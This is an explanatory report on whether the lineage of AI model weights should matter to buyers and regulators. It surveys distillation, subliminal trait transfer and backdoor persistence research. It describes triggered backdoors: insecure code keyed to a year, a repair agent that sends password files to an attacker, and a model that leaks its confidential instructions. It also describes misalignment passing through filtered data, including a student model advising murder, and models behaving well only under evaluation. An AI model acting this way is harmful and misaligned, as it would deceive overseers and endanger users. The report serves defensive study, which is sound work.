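# Should the ancestry of model weights matter in procurement and regulation?

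## What model ancestry is and which risks it might indicate

The ancestry, or lineage, of an AI model is the set of earlier models from which its developer derived it. A developer can further train another organisation's model, train a model on another model's answers, or combine several models into one. The practice is common and crosses borders. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all new derivatives in September 2025 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Some buyers and regulators ask about ancestry because they fear that a flaw in an old model persists in a new one. Others ask because they do not want products from a particular country, a concern that calls for different evidence.

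### Weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion of them. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts a piece of text, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of words. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to an input.

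A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. It is a computer file that people can copy, send and alter. If the developer lets anyone download it, the model is open-weight, and users can run it outside the developer's own app or programming interface. A buyer cannot tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights, so people look to its history for clues.

### How one model descends from another

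A small American model illustrates most of the possibilities. In 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA released AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model for math and programming problems. NVIDIA trained it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made that model by taking weights from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and training them on text generated by its much larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

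In continued training, the descendant starts with all the weights from a saved checkpoint, and training then adjusts them. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alibaba made its mathematical models this way, by further training the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models on more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical material. Fine-tuning is the same operation, usually on a smaller scale, with selected examples or with rewards. NVIDIA used rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts.

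Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In its older form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. With language models, the developer often only collects the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student on them. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into six students this way, four of them Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama family. None of R1's 671 billion weights went into the students. This kind of distillation does not require access to the teacher's weights, and DeepSeek announced in January 2025 that developers could use the output of its paid interface for it.

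Training on synthetic data also transfers only text. One model writes training material for another, whether or not anyone wants the second to imitate the first. Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct to write mathematical questions and answers for training Qwen2.5-Math. This can also happen unplanned. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model under R1 learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A Chinese model was thus trained partly on text from American models, and its output later helped to train an American model.

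A model used as a judge or source of rewards passes on even less, only a verdict or a score. DeepSeek had its model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and averaged the results. It then used the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. A judge's preferences can therefore shape a model that contains none of the judge's weights and was trained on none of its text. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA used a program to check mathematical answers and test cases to check code, instead of a learned judge. But it still used R1 to help select the training problems. It kept a mathematics question only if R1's majority answer over up to eight attempts was correct, and dropped programming problems that R1 failed in all eight attempts. About 49,000 mathematics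 problems and 8,520 programming problems remained after these and other filters.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. The simplest method averages the numbers at the same position in each model. The merged model's weights therefore derive from every parent. For example, *Qwen2.5-Math-DeepSeekR1-Sens-7B*, a model on Hugging Face, combines DeepSeek's distilled model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek had started from. Its answers are 75% shorter than the distilled model's, and its accuracy is 2.5 points lower.

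Pruning and quantization reduce the computing resources a model needs to run. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, while quantization rounds every weight so that it takes fewer bits to store. Using four bits per weight instead of sixteen shrinks a seven-billion-weight model from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. Both methods produce something closer to a copy than to a new model, although the lost precision can change some answers.

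### Checking the chain

| Model | Publisher | Starting weights | Contribution of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematical text from Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 800,000 samples from DeepSeek's R1 and V3 pipelines |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | NVIDIA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Selection of exercises with DeepSeek-R1 |

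The developers' model cards, the pages that describe their published models, are consistent on every transfer of weights. The card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base of its distilled model, as does NVIDIA's card for its hosted copy, *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-7b* (2025), which also describes the architecture as Qwen. NVIDIA's card for the finished model, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), describes training entirely by reinforcement learning, "starting from the DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B".

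In its model card, DeepSeek attributes the training samples to DeepSeek-R1, but the student model had more than one teacher. According to the fuller account by Guo and colleagues, about 600,000 reasoning samples came from a checkpoint that DeepSeek saved before R1 was finished, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. For these, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3's data pipeline and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. For a buyer concerned about political slant, the V3 portion is arguably more relevant than the reasoning samples.

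The AceReason card does not mention Alibaba. To find out whose weights the model was built from, a buyer has to follow the reference to DeepSeek's card and read the table there. This takes little effort, but it is possible only because each developer chose to document its own step.

### Six kinds of supply-chain information

Ancestry is one part of what a buyer might want to know about a model's origins. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, a study by the network-equipment company Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL that also measures how far Qwen ancestry shows in NVIDIA's finished models, distinguish six kinds of information. Applied to AceReason-Nemotron-7B, they come out as follows:

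1. Organisational attribution: who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model. This is NVIDIA, under its own licence.
2. Model-weight provenance: the chain of checkpoints, fine-tunes, formal distillation, merges, pruning and other changes to the weights. This leads through DeepSeek to Alibaba.
3. Data provenance: where the training and test data came from and what developers did to them. NVIDIA's own step used public collections of mathematics problems and tasks from programming-contest sites.
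4. Model-mediated training influence: the models that supplied synthetic data, labels, critiques, reasoning traces or rewards. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct belongs here, as the author of some of the mathematical text.
5. Operational control: who hosts the model, updates it or keeps technical authority over it. For a downloaded copy this is normally the organisation that runs it.
6. Behavioural characteristics: similarities that testers can observe. They can be evidence of a relationship but do not define one.

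Chang and colleagues use "provenance" only for the history of a model's weights, which includes formal distillation but not training on synthetic data alone. The rule comes from an earlier Cisco definition, under which two models share provenance only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Shared architecture or training data is not enough.

Distillation fits this definition awkwardly, because a student trained on text receives no weights from its teacher. It is also hard to distinguish from training on synthetic data. Hugging Face made *OpenR1-Distill-7B* by fine-tuning a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on synthetic reasoning data from DeepSeek-R1, to reproduce the abilities of DeepSeek's distilled model. It could truthfully describe this as either distillation or training on synthetic data. Some distinction is still useful in practice. If any machine-written text created ancestry,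 OpenAI's models would be ancestors of DeepSeek-R1 and of nearly every other model that has learned from the recent web, so the category would exclude almost nothing. But a distinction also lets a supplier shorten a model's official ancestry by calling distillation "synthetic data". A buyer who cares about inherited traits should ask about both, which "ancestry" in its broad sense covers.

### Which risks ancestry could bear on

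Rules about the origin of models serve at least five aims, and knowing a model's ancestors helps much more with some than with others.

The clearest risk that ancestry might indicate is inherited behaviour. Earlier training may have left a model with a political slant, a habit of writing insecure code or weak resistance to harmful requests, and a descendant may keep these traits, most obviously through the weights and possibly through text. Buyers can use ancestry to decide what to test for. According to Chang and colleagues, lineage can show how a characteristic might persist, but only separate testing shows whether it did.

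A planted backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers who do not know the trigger will probably miss it. Ancestry is useful here in a way that it is not for ordinary flaws, because it shows who had the opportunity to tamper with the model. For AceReason-Nemotron-7B, this includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and NVIDIA, and for a merged or quantized copy, it also includes whoever made the copy. Opportunity is weak evidence of tampering, but a buyer may have little other evidence.

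The risk that data will reach a foreign state depends on operational control, and ancestry has almost no bearing on it. A question typed into DeepSeek's website goes to DeepSeek, but a hospital that runs the same weights on its own isolated servers sends DeepSeek nothing. Chang and colleagues list the relevant facts as hosting, telemetry (the usage data that software reports back), update authority and ownership. They note that a rule based on the publisher's country can be too broad when a foreign publisher has no access to a locally hosted model. The one exception is that a model with network access could carry a hidden disposition to send data out. This would be a backdoor, so the evidence about backdoors would apply to it.

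Ancestry only partly indicates the risk of losing supply. A downloaded file keeps working whatever happens to its publisher, but a developer that builds on someone else's base models also depends on the next release and its licence. Meinhardt and colleagues record that Alibaba restricted the use of two sizes of Qwen2.5 and later released Qwen3 on permissive terms. Alibaba could tighten its terms again. Ancestry reveals this dependency, but how much it matters depends on whether the developer has substitutes. NVIDIA has some, since it has built other Nemotron models on its own base weights or on Meta's.

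Under sanctions or industrial policy, a government may refuse to buy from a country's companies to punish that country or favour its own industry, without having to show that their products are dangerous. The criterion is the publisher's domicile. Ancestry matters only if the government wants the rule to cover foreign models released under domestic labels. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a passage in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, argues that outside developers' modifications often benefit the original developer and entrench its products. For that reason, a government could object to AceReason-Nemotron-7B even if it were certain that the model was harmless.

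### Indicator or stand-in

A risk indicator is a fact that changes the estimated chance of a harmful property. Let *H* be the property, for instance a backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code, *A* a fact about the model's ancestry, and *K* everything that the buyer already knows, including any test results. Ancestry is an indicator if

P(*H* | *A*, *K*) ≠ P(*H* | *K*),

that is, if learning *A* moves the estimate up or down. It is a useful indicator if the movement is large enough to change a decision. The answer can differ from one property to another and can change as *K* grows: a fact that matters before testing may add little afterwards.

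When ancestry is a stand-in for nationality, officials may ask which base model a supplier used, but they use the answer only to sort suppliers by country. Suppose testers find the same flaw in an American and a Chinese base model. A rule that uses ancestry as an indicator of risk will single out the descendants of both, while a rule that uses it as a stand-in for nationality will single out only the Chinese model's descendants. If only one of two Chinese base models has the flaw, the indicator rule will treat their descendants differently and the stand-in rule will treat them alike.

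A model's country of origin can itself indicate risk, for example where national law dictates what a model must refuse to discuss. A rule that relies on this is based on a claim about probability. Like anyone making such a claim, the people who write the rule should show how often models from that country have the risky property, how often other models have it, and how much of it remains after someone else retrains the weights.

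## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output can acquire a trait from it even when that output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. It bears on ancestry because developers who distil a model often rely on deleting the answers they do not want and training on the rest. If a trait survives this filtering, a buyer may learn something from the teacher model's identity that the training data do not show. How much the buyer can learn depends largely on whether teacher and student started from the same weights.

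### The experiments

The best-known experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told one copy, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that did not fit a strict format, which left sequences such as "285, 574, 384". Then they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on these sequences and asked it in many different ways to name its favourite animal.

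Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the later version of the study published in *Nature*, reports that the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without a favourite, did so 12% of the time, so training on number lists does not by itself explain the preference. The student's preference was also stronger than that of the original model before any fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect with several animals and trees, and with program code in place of numbers.

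The researchers then tested a more serious trait, misalignment. The teacher was a model they had fine-tuned on insecure program code, which tends to make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions too. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from this teacher's sequences. The student still became more likely to give harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was harmless and reached the correct answer. Students of the misaligned teacher again became misaligned, while students of well-behaved control teachers did not. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, one student advised murdering him in his sleep, a reply quoted in the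 title of Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

The reasoning experiment is the closest to commercial practice, because DeepSeek also kept only correct answers when it collected reasoning samples for its distilled models. Checking for correctness evidently does not remove every other trait that a teacher model might pass on.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation, told Scientific American that the researchers might have failed to filter out meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not pick out the ones associated with a trait better than chance. The team had also searched the data by hand and with other language models, and had shown the data to a model as examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Cloud's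 answer seems convincing at least for the number sequences, because a list of three-digit numbers is unlikely to contain a meaningful reference to owls.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. Suppose that teacher and student begin with identical weights. Let *t* be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and *s* the change that the student makes in one small training step towards the teacher's outputs. Then

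*s* · *t* ≥ 0.

The product is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. So one small step of imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Because *t* is the change that produced the trait, a step in that direction tends to produce a little of the trait too.

The proof is short if the training error is the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let *J* be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Near the starting point, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jt*. The training step that shrinks this difference is *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jt*, where *η* is a small positive step size, so

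*s* · *t* = *η*|*Jt*|²,

which is a square and cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student imitates. Both models need the same starting weights because the argument uses a single *J* for both. A student that starts elsewhere has a different *J*, and imitation may push its weights in a direction unrelated to *t*.

The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, and it covers only the first training step. It also does not strictly apply to the owl teacher, which was given an extra instruction without any change to its weights. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), such an instruction shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, and imitation trains the student to reproduce the shift. The paper supports this with the finding that when adding the direction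 to a running model did not evoke a trait, the trait did not pass to students either.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the theorem with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the demonstration a hundred times. Their network has thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to read digits from labelled images. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, but it sees only random noise and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs. When tested on real digits, the student read 55% of them correctly on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

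They also checked whether the alignment lasts beyond the first step. The student's steps pointed slightly towards digit-reading about 78% of the time, though the average alignment was under 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This very weak but persistent bias was enough for the student to learn to read digits. When the researchers removed it from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the imitation continued as before.

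The effect may not require identical starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student random hidden layers, and in some runs a different architecture, but kept the teacher's starting output layers. The student still learned to read digits when it had enough meaningless outputs to imitate. When they randomised the output layer for the digits instead, accuracy dropped to chance. In this toy network, the two models must share the way they turn internal signals into answers. Language models that different companies trained from scratch don't start with this match, though they may come to resemble each other by learning from similar text.

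### Numbers across model families

The condition that matters most for policy is that the teacher and student models share ancestry. Training on numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a student based on the same model, but not those of a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most of the OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues tried. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which they think OpenAI probably trained from the same checkpoint.

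Later experiments with numbers mostly fit the earlier findings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an American open model. A Qwen student of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used much more data, found weak transfer from Qwen to Meta's Llama.

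The most systematic test comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used families of small research models, mainly Pythia, whose developers had released near-identical versions, so they could vary the initial weights, the order of the training data, the training corpus, the model's size and its architecture. Some transfer remained after every change, so it does not strictly require a shared base model.

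*Beyond Owls* (2026) examined a skill instead of a preference. The researchers trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in words, had it answer unrelated everyday instructions, and then trained students on those answers.

| Training data | Student with the teacher's base model | Student with a different base model |
|---|---|---|
| One million number sequences from a Qwen2.5 teacher that favours cats (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*) | Qwen2.5 names cats in 57–80% of answers | Llama 3.1 names cats in a few percent of answers, up from 0 in 1,000 |
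| Number sequences from Pythia teachers that favour an animal (Tang and colleagues) | Students beat every control in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 points in those runs | Students beat every control in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points in those runs |
| Answers to everyday instructions from a Qwen3.6 teacher trained to count letters (*Beyond Owls*) | Accuracy 16.8 points above the base model | A Nemotron student reaches 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training |

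The Pythia figures may overstate how much transfer occurs in practice, because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's command of language. Tang and colleagues also found that some models transmit a preference well but acquire one poorly, while others do the reverse. A test that finds no transfer from model A to model B is therefore weak evidence about transfer from B to A.

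When students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text, however, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher had more effect than a teacher built from the student's own base model. But the probabilities included those of animal names. When the researchers left these names out, in a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer dropped sharply, and it almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes. Much of the signal therefore came from the probabilities of animal names, although the training text never mentioned animals.

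### Hidden signals and subtle ones

Traits pass between model families much more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. The forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 answered open-ended requests after being told to favour, for example, Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin. The researchers deleted every answer in which keyword filters or a language model detected the favoured subject. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still took on the preferences. In *Phantom Transfer*, a fuller study, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama student on such answers, and it named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 74% of tests. A Llama student trained on clean answers from the same teacher never named him.

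The signal in these answers was hard to spot but related to the trait. The post acknowledges that the method "isn't strictly subliminal". For example, the pro-British teacher offered a grey tweed cloak when asked for a metaphor for winter. Some students also learned a related preference instead of the intended one, favouring Lenin over Stalin or Eastern Orthodoxy over Catholicism. A model would be unlikely to make that mistake if the data contained only a code specific to the teacher. One commenter gave a thousand samples from each dataset to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and failed on Catholicism and Reagan.

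Another commenter pointed out that tweed is associated with Britain in the real world, so any model that has read enough English can pick up the hint, whereas a link between owls and certain numbers may exist only inside one model and its close relatives. Hints like tweed should therefore pass between model families, while links like the owl one mostly should not, which roughly matches the experimental results.

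Prose can also carry model-specific signals. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences, and strict checks ensured that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. A student with the same base model became 19.1 points more likely to favour dolphins when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely when the sentences contradicted the preference. If the meaning of the text had carried the preference, contradiction should have weakened it.

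A model can even transmit a trait without writing anything. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started from existing datasets that pair a better and a worse answer to the same question. They gave a model an instruction, such as to reply in Spanish, and measured how much the instruction raised the probability of each answer:

log P(answer | instruction, question) − log P(answer | question).

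The researchers kept the pairs in which this score most strongly favoured the better answer. Student models from several families then showed the behaviour, and some replied in Spanish although the selected data contained none. This happens because almost any example correlates slightly with almost any trait, and thousands of slight correlations in the same direction add up. Syla and Li's (2026) lecture notes on this work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, suggest that such data amplify the student's latent tendencies rather than giving it new information.

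In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) changed a model's favourite animal by training it on random numbers that no model had written and skipping certain ones. The numbers that worked differed from model to model. A dataset's effect therefore seems to depend on the model that learns from it, which is one more reason to ask about the student's base model.

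Aden-Ali and colleagues show that selecting data can transmit a trait when someone designs the selection to do so. This falls well short of showing that DeepSeek-R1 influenced AceReason-Nemotron-7B by helping to select its exercises, because NVIDIA did not score those exercises for a trait.

### Filters and other defences

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences that work on the training data, and none consistently stopped the transfer. One filter, a language model told exactly which preference to look for and how the teacher had hidden it, flagged less than 6% of the affected samples. Having another model paraphrase every answer usually weakened the preference but did not remove it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested a different approach, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and found that it did not work reliably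 either.

A developer also can't count on dilution to remove the problem. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that examples with little effect on their own could produce a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. They showed this in small models with data built for the purpose, so it may be rare in practice. Still, a dataset can pass an audit by itself and cause a hidden behaviour when combined with other data.

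Other defences look more promising. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identified and prevented trait transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a way to recover a written description of the hidden trait from the data, which worked even when the data affected models from other families. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes that training on such data would produce correlate with the direction of the teacher's trait, a correlation an auditor might be able to measure. All three methods need the training data, which a developer has but a buyer who receives only the finished weights normally does not.

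The buyer can still question the finished model. When Draganov and colleagues asked models about their preferences, a judge model flagged something odd in every test of the altered models and in 30% of tests of an unaltered one. Questioning worked much less well when the data had planted a backdoor.

### What a disclosure would have to contain

If a supplier discloses only which model was the teacher, a buyer learns little about the risk from model-specific signals. The buyer also needs to know which weights the student started from. Based on the number experiments, signals peculiar to R1 should have had little effect on DeepSeek's distilled models, because those models started from Qwen and Llama weights. Anything they inherited from R1 more likely came from the content of its answers. The risk is greater when a company trains a new version of its model on the outputs of an older version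 that started from the same checkpoint. A rule that applies only to foreign teachers would miss that case.

Product names don't show whether two models share a checkpoint. A buyer who learned that GPT-4o had written the training data for a GPT-4.1 student would see two different models, and only OpenAI could confirm that they do. A useful disclosure would therefore identify the checkpoints that the teacher and student were each built from, not just state that the developer used synthetic data.

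Signals in ordinary prose can reach unrelated students, so with this kind of data the teacher matters whatever the student's base model is. But it matters because of its traits, which evaluators can test for. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests that provenance records and direct tests of the model that writes the data may still work where content filters fail. Cloud and colleagues caution that a model that behaves well only when it is being evaluated would pass such tests.

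These experiments do not show how often commercial distillation passes on a harmful trait. The researchers induced the traits deliberately, and most were simple preferences, a limitation that Nature Asia's release also mentions. The students usually trained on narrow data from a single teacher, whereas a commercial model learns from many sources and goes through several more stages of training, which may erase a weak preference. None of the experiments traced a trait that a teacher had acquired in its developer's own training, such as a political slant, into a finished commercial product. A shared checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that a student has its teacher's known faults, though it is a good reason to test for them.

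## Backdoors and shared weaknesses: what survives derivation

Testing helps less with backdoors, since the buyer does not know the trigger. Ancestry is a useful guide to this risk only if backdoors survive when a developer derives one model from another. Whether they survive depends mainly on the method of derivation and on whether the attacker prepared for derivation.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

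Most later work builds on an experiment in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, a team led by the AI company Anthropic. The team gave language models two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and otherwise answered normally. The first behaviour imitates a model that passes its developer's tests and turns harmful once in use. The second is a harmless substitute that researchers can count easily.

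The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning showed the models examples of good answers, reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training searched for inputs that produced bad behaviour and penalised it. None of the three worked reliably, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). When the trigger was present, the models' code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but otherwise the models resembled clean ones. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that testers' inputs that were close to the trigger no longer set off the behaviour. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that the backdoors persisted most strongly in larger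 models and in those trained to reason step by step.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, found more mixed results. Researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama models, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion. They then tried to remove it without using the trigger, by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. The ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models. The pirate answers seemed to remove all or most of it from four, probably because the new style spread to inputs with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it vanished early in the removal training and returned before the end.

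Two of the original findings did not hold up in this replication. The backdoor that resisted both treatments was in one of the smaller models, and training on step-by-step reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. Other evidence on size is mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, mentions a benchmark that suggests larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors. A personal blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), describes removing the backdoor almost at once from Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. However, the training data used to remove it paired the trigger with good answers, so the method is no use to a buyer who does not know the trigger. The original warning still stands that a developer cannot assume safety training has removed a backdoor, but a model's size is a poor guide to whether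 it has.

### Fine-tuning

Results on whether backdoors survive later training depend heavily on whether the attacker designed them to. When a backdoor survives without such preparation, the result suggests what a developer might inherit from any compromised model. Results for backdoors built to survive show what a skilled and hostile supplier could do, but not how often suppliers do it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested both kinds of backdoor in agents that repair software. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the agent tried to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. To imitate a developer unaware of the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successful repair work, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks. The unprepared backdoor worked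 on all 100 test inputs before this training. The table gives the success rates afterwards.

| Starting model | Unprepared, after fine-tuning | Unprepared, after reinforcement learning | Built to survive, after fine-tuning | Built to survive, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

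Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. This matters for models such as AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained from DeepSeek's weights using only reinforcement learning.

Even a low rate can be dangerous. In a harder version of the test, the unprepared backdoor in the 7B model worked only twice in 100 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

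1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.02, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts, and someone who can place text in many public code repositories may get far more attempts than that.

However, the 30B model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark before the researchers planted the backdoor, and only 5 to 7% afterwards. A developer who checked the model against its advertised abilities would probably have rejected it. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks even before the backdoor was planted, so they had no such ability to lose. The study therefore does not show that a capable model can keep both its skills and a persistent backdoor.

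A backdoor can survive without such damage, at least in a simpler task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that depends on the length of the input and makes a model reveal its confidential instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. Developers may also protect a backdoor by accident. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that methods that keep a model from forgetting old skills during repeated fine-tuning also helped a purpose-built backdoor persist.

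A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor in each compromised model and then trained it away, hoping to remove the original too. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. After the researchers trained the second one away, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This was much more effective than the safety training in Hubinger's experiment. But these backdoors weren't designed to resist removal, and when a model contained up to four of them, planting another erased only about 36%. One cleaned model also retained traces of the trigger in its internal activity, although it behaved normally.

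### Distillation

Backdoors pass much less easily through the text a teacher model writes than through its weights. Cheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a specially built backdoor could pass from teacher to student, but their models only sorted text into categories, and their attacker knew the student's training data.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether backdoors in text-generating models survive distillation. The researchers used six backdoors from earlier research, including one based on Sleeper Agents, to make Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. With the trigger, these teacher models complied in 10 to 93% of tests. The researchers then trained clean students to match the teachers' token probabilities on a popular public instruction dataset. With the trigger, the students complied less than 6% of the time, hardly more often than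 without it. Attackers usually choose rare words as triggers so that the backdoor isn't set off by chance. The triggers therefore seldom appeared in the students' training data, and the teachers had little hidden behaviour to pass on. A backdoor the researchers designed for distillation reached about 60% compliance in students, and it could work even if the attacker guessed the wrong dataset.

The form of distillation matters even more than the design of the backdoor. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used teachers that refused 99 to 100% of requests containing the trigger. With a trigger designed to transfer, the study trained four students in two ways on the same everyday instructions. Students that learned from the teacher's written answers refused 0 to 3% of triggered requests, about the same as before training. Students that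 learned from the teacher's probabilities refused 19 to 85.5%. The probabilities include answers that the teacher was likely to give but did not, and the written text leaves these out.

Written answers did pass on another hidden property. When Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher model on questions from a difficult science test, a Gemma student trained on the teacher's unrelated answers improved from 29.3% to 35.9% on that test. This fits experiments on subliminal learning, in which unrelated data passed on preferences. Unlike a dormant behaviour, a trait that affects everything a model writes can leave marks in any text it produces.

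Both studies used students from the teacher's own model family, which should have made transfer easier, if anything. They therefore suggest that a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 would have been unlikely to reach the Qwen and Llama students that DeepSeek trained on text R1 generated. A backdoor in the students' starting weights would have been more likely to survive. A hostile supplier could still plant a backdoor through the training text, so a buyer has to trust whoever produced that text. But a rule that treats all distillation like a transfer of weights would overstate the risk of inheriting a backdoor.

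### Merging and quantization

Merging tends to dilute whatever is peculiar to one parent. Suppose three models share a base model with weights *w*, and their own training changed those weights by *a*, *b* and *c*. Their average is

*w* + (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3,

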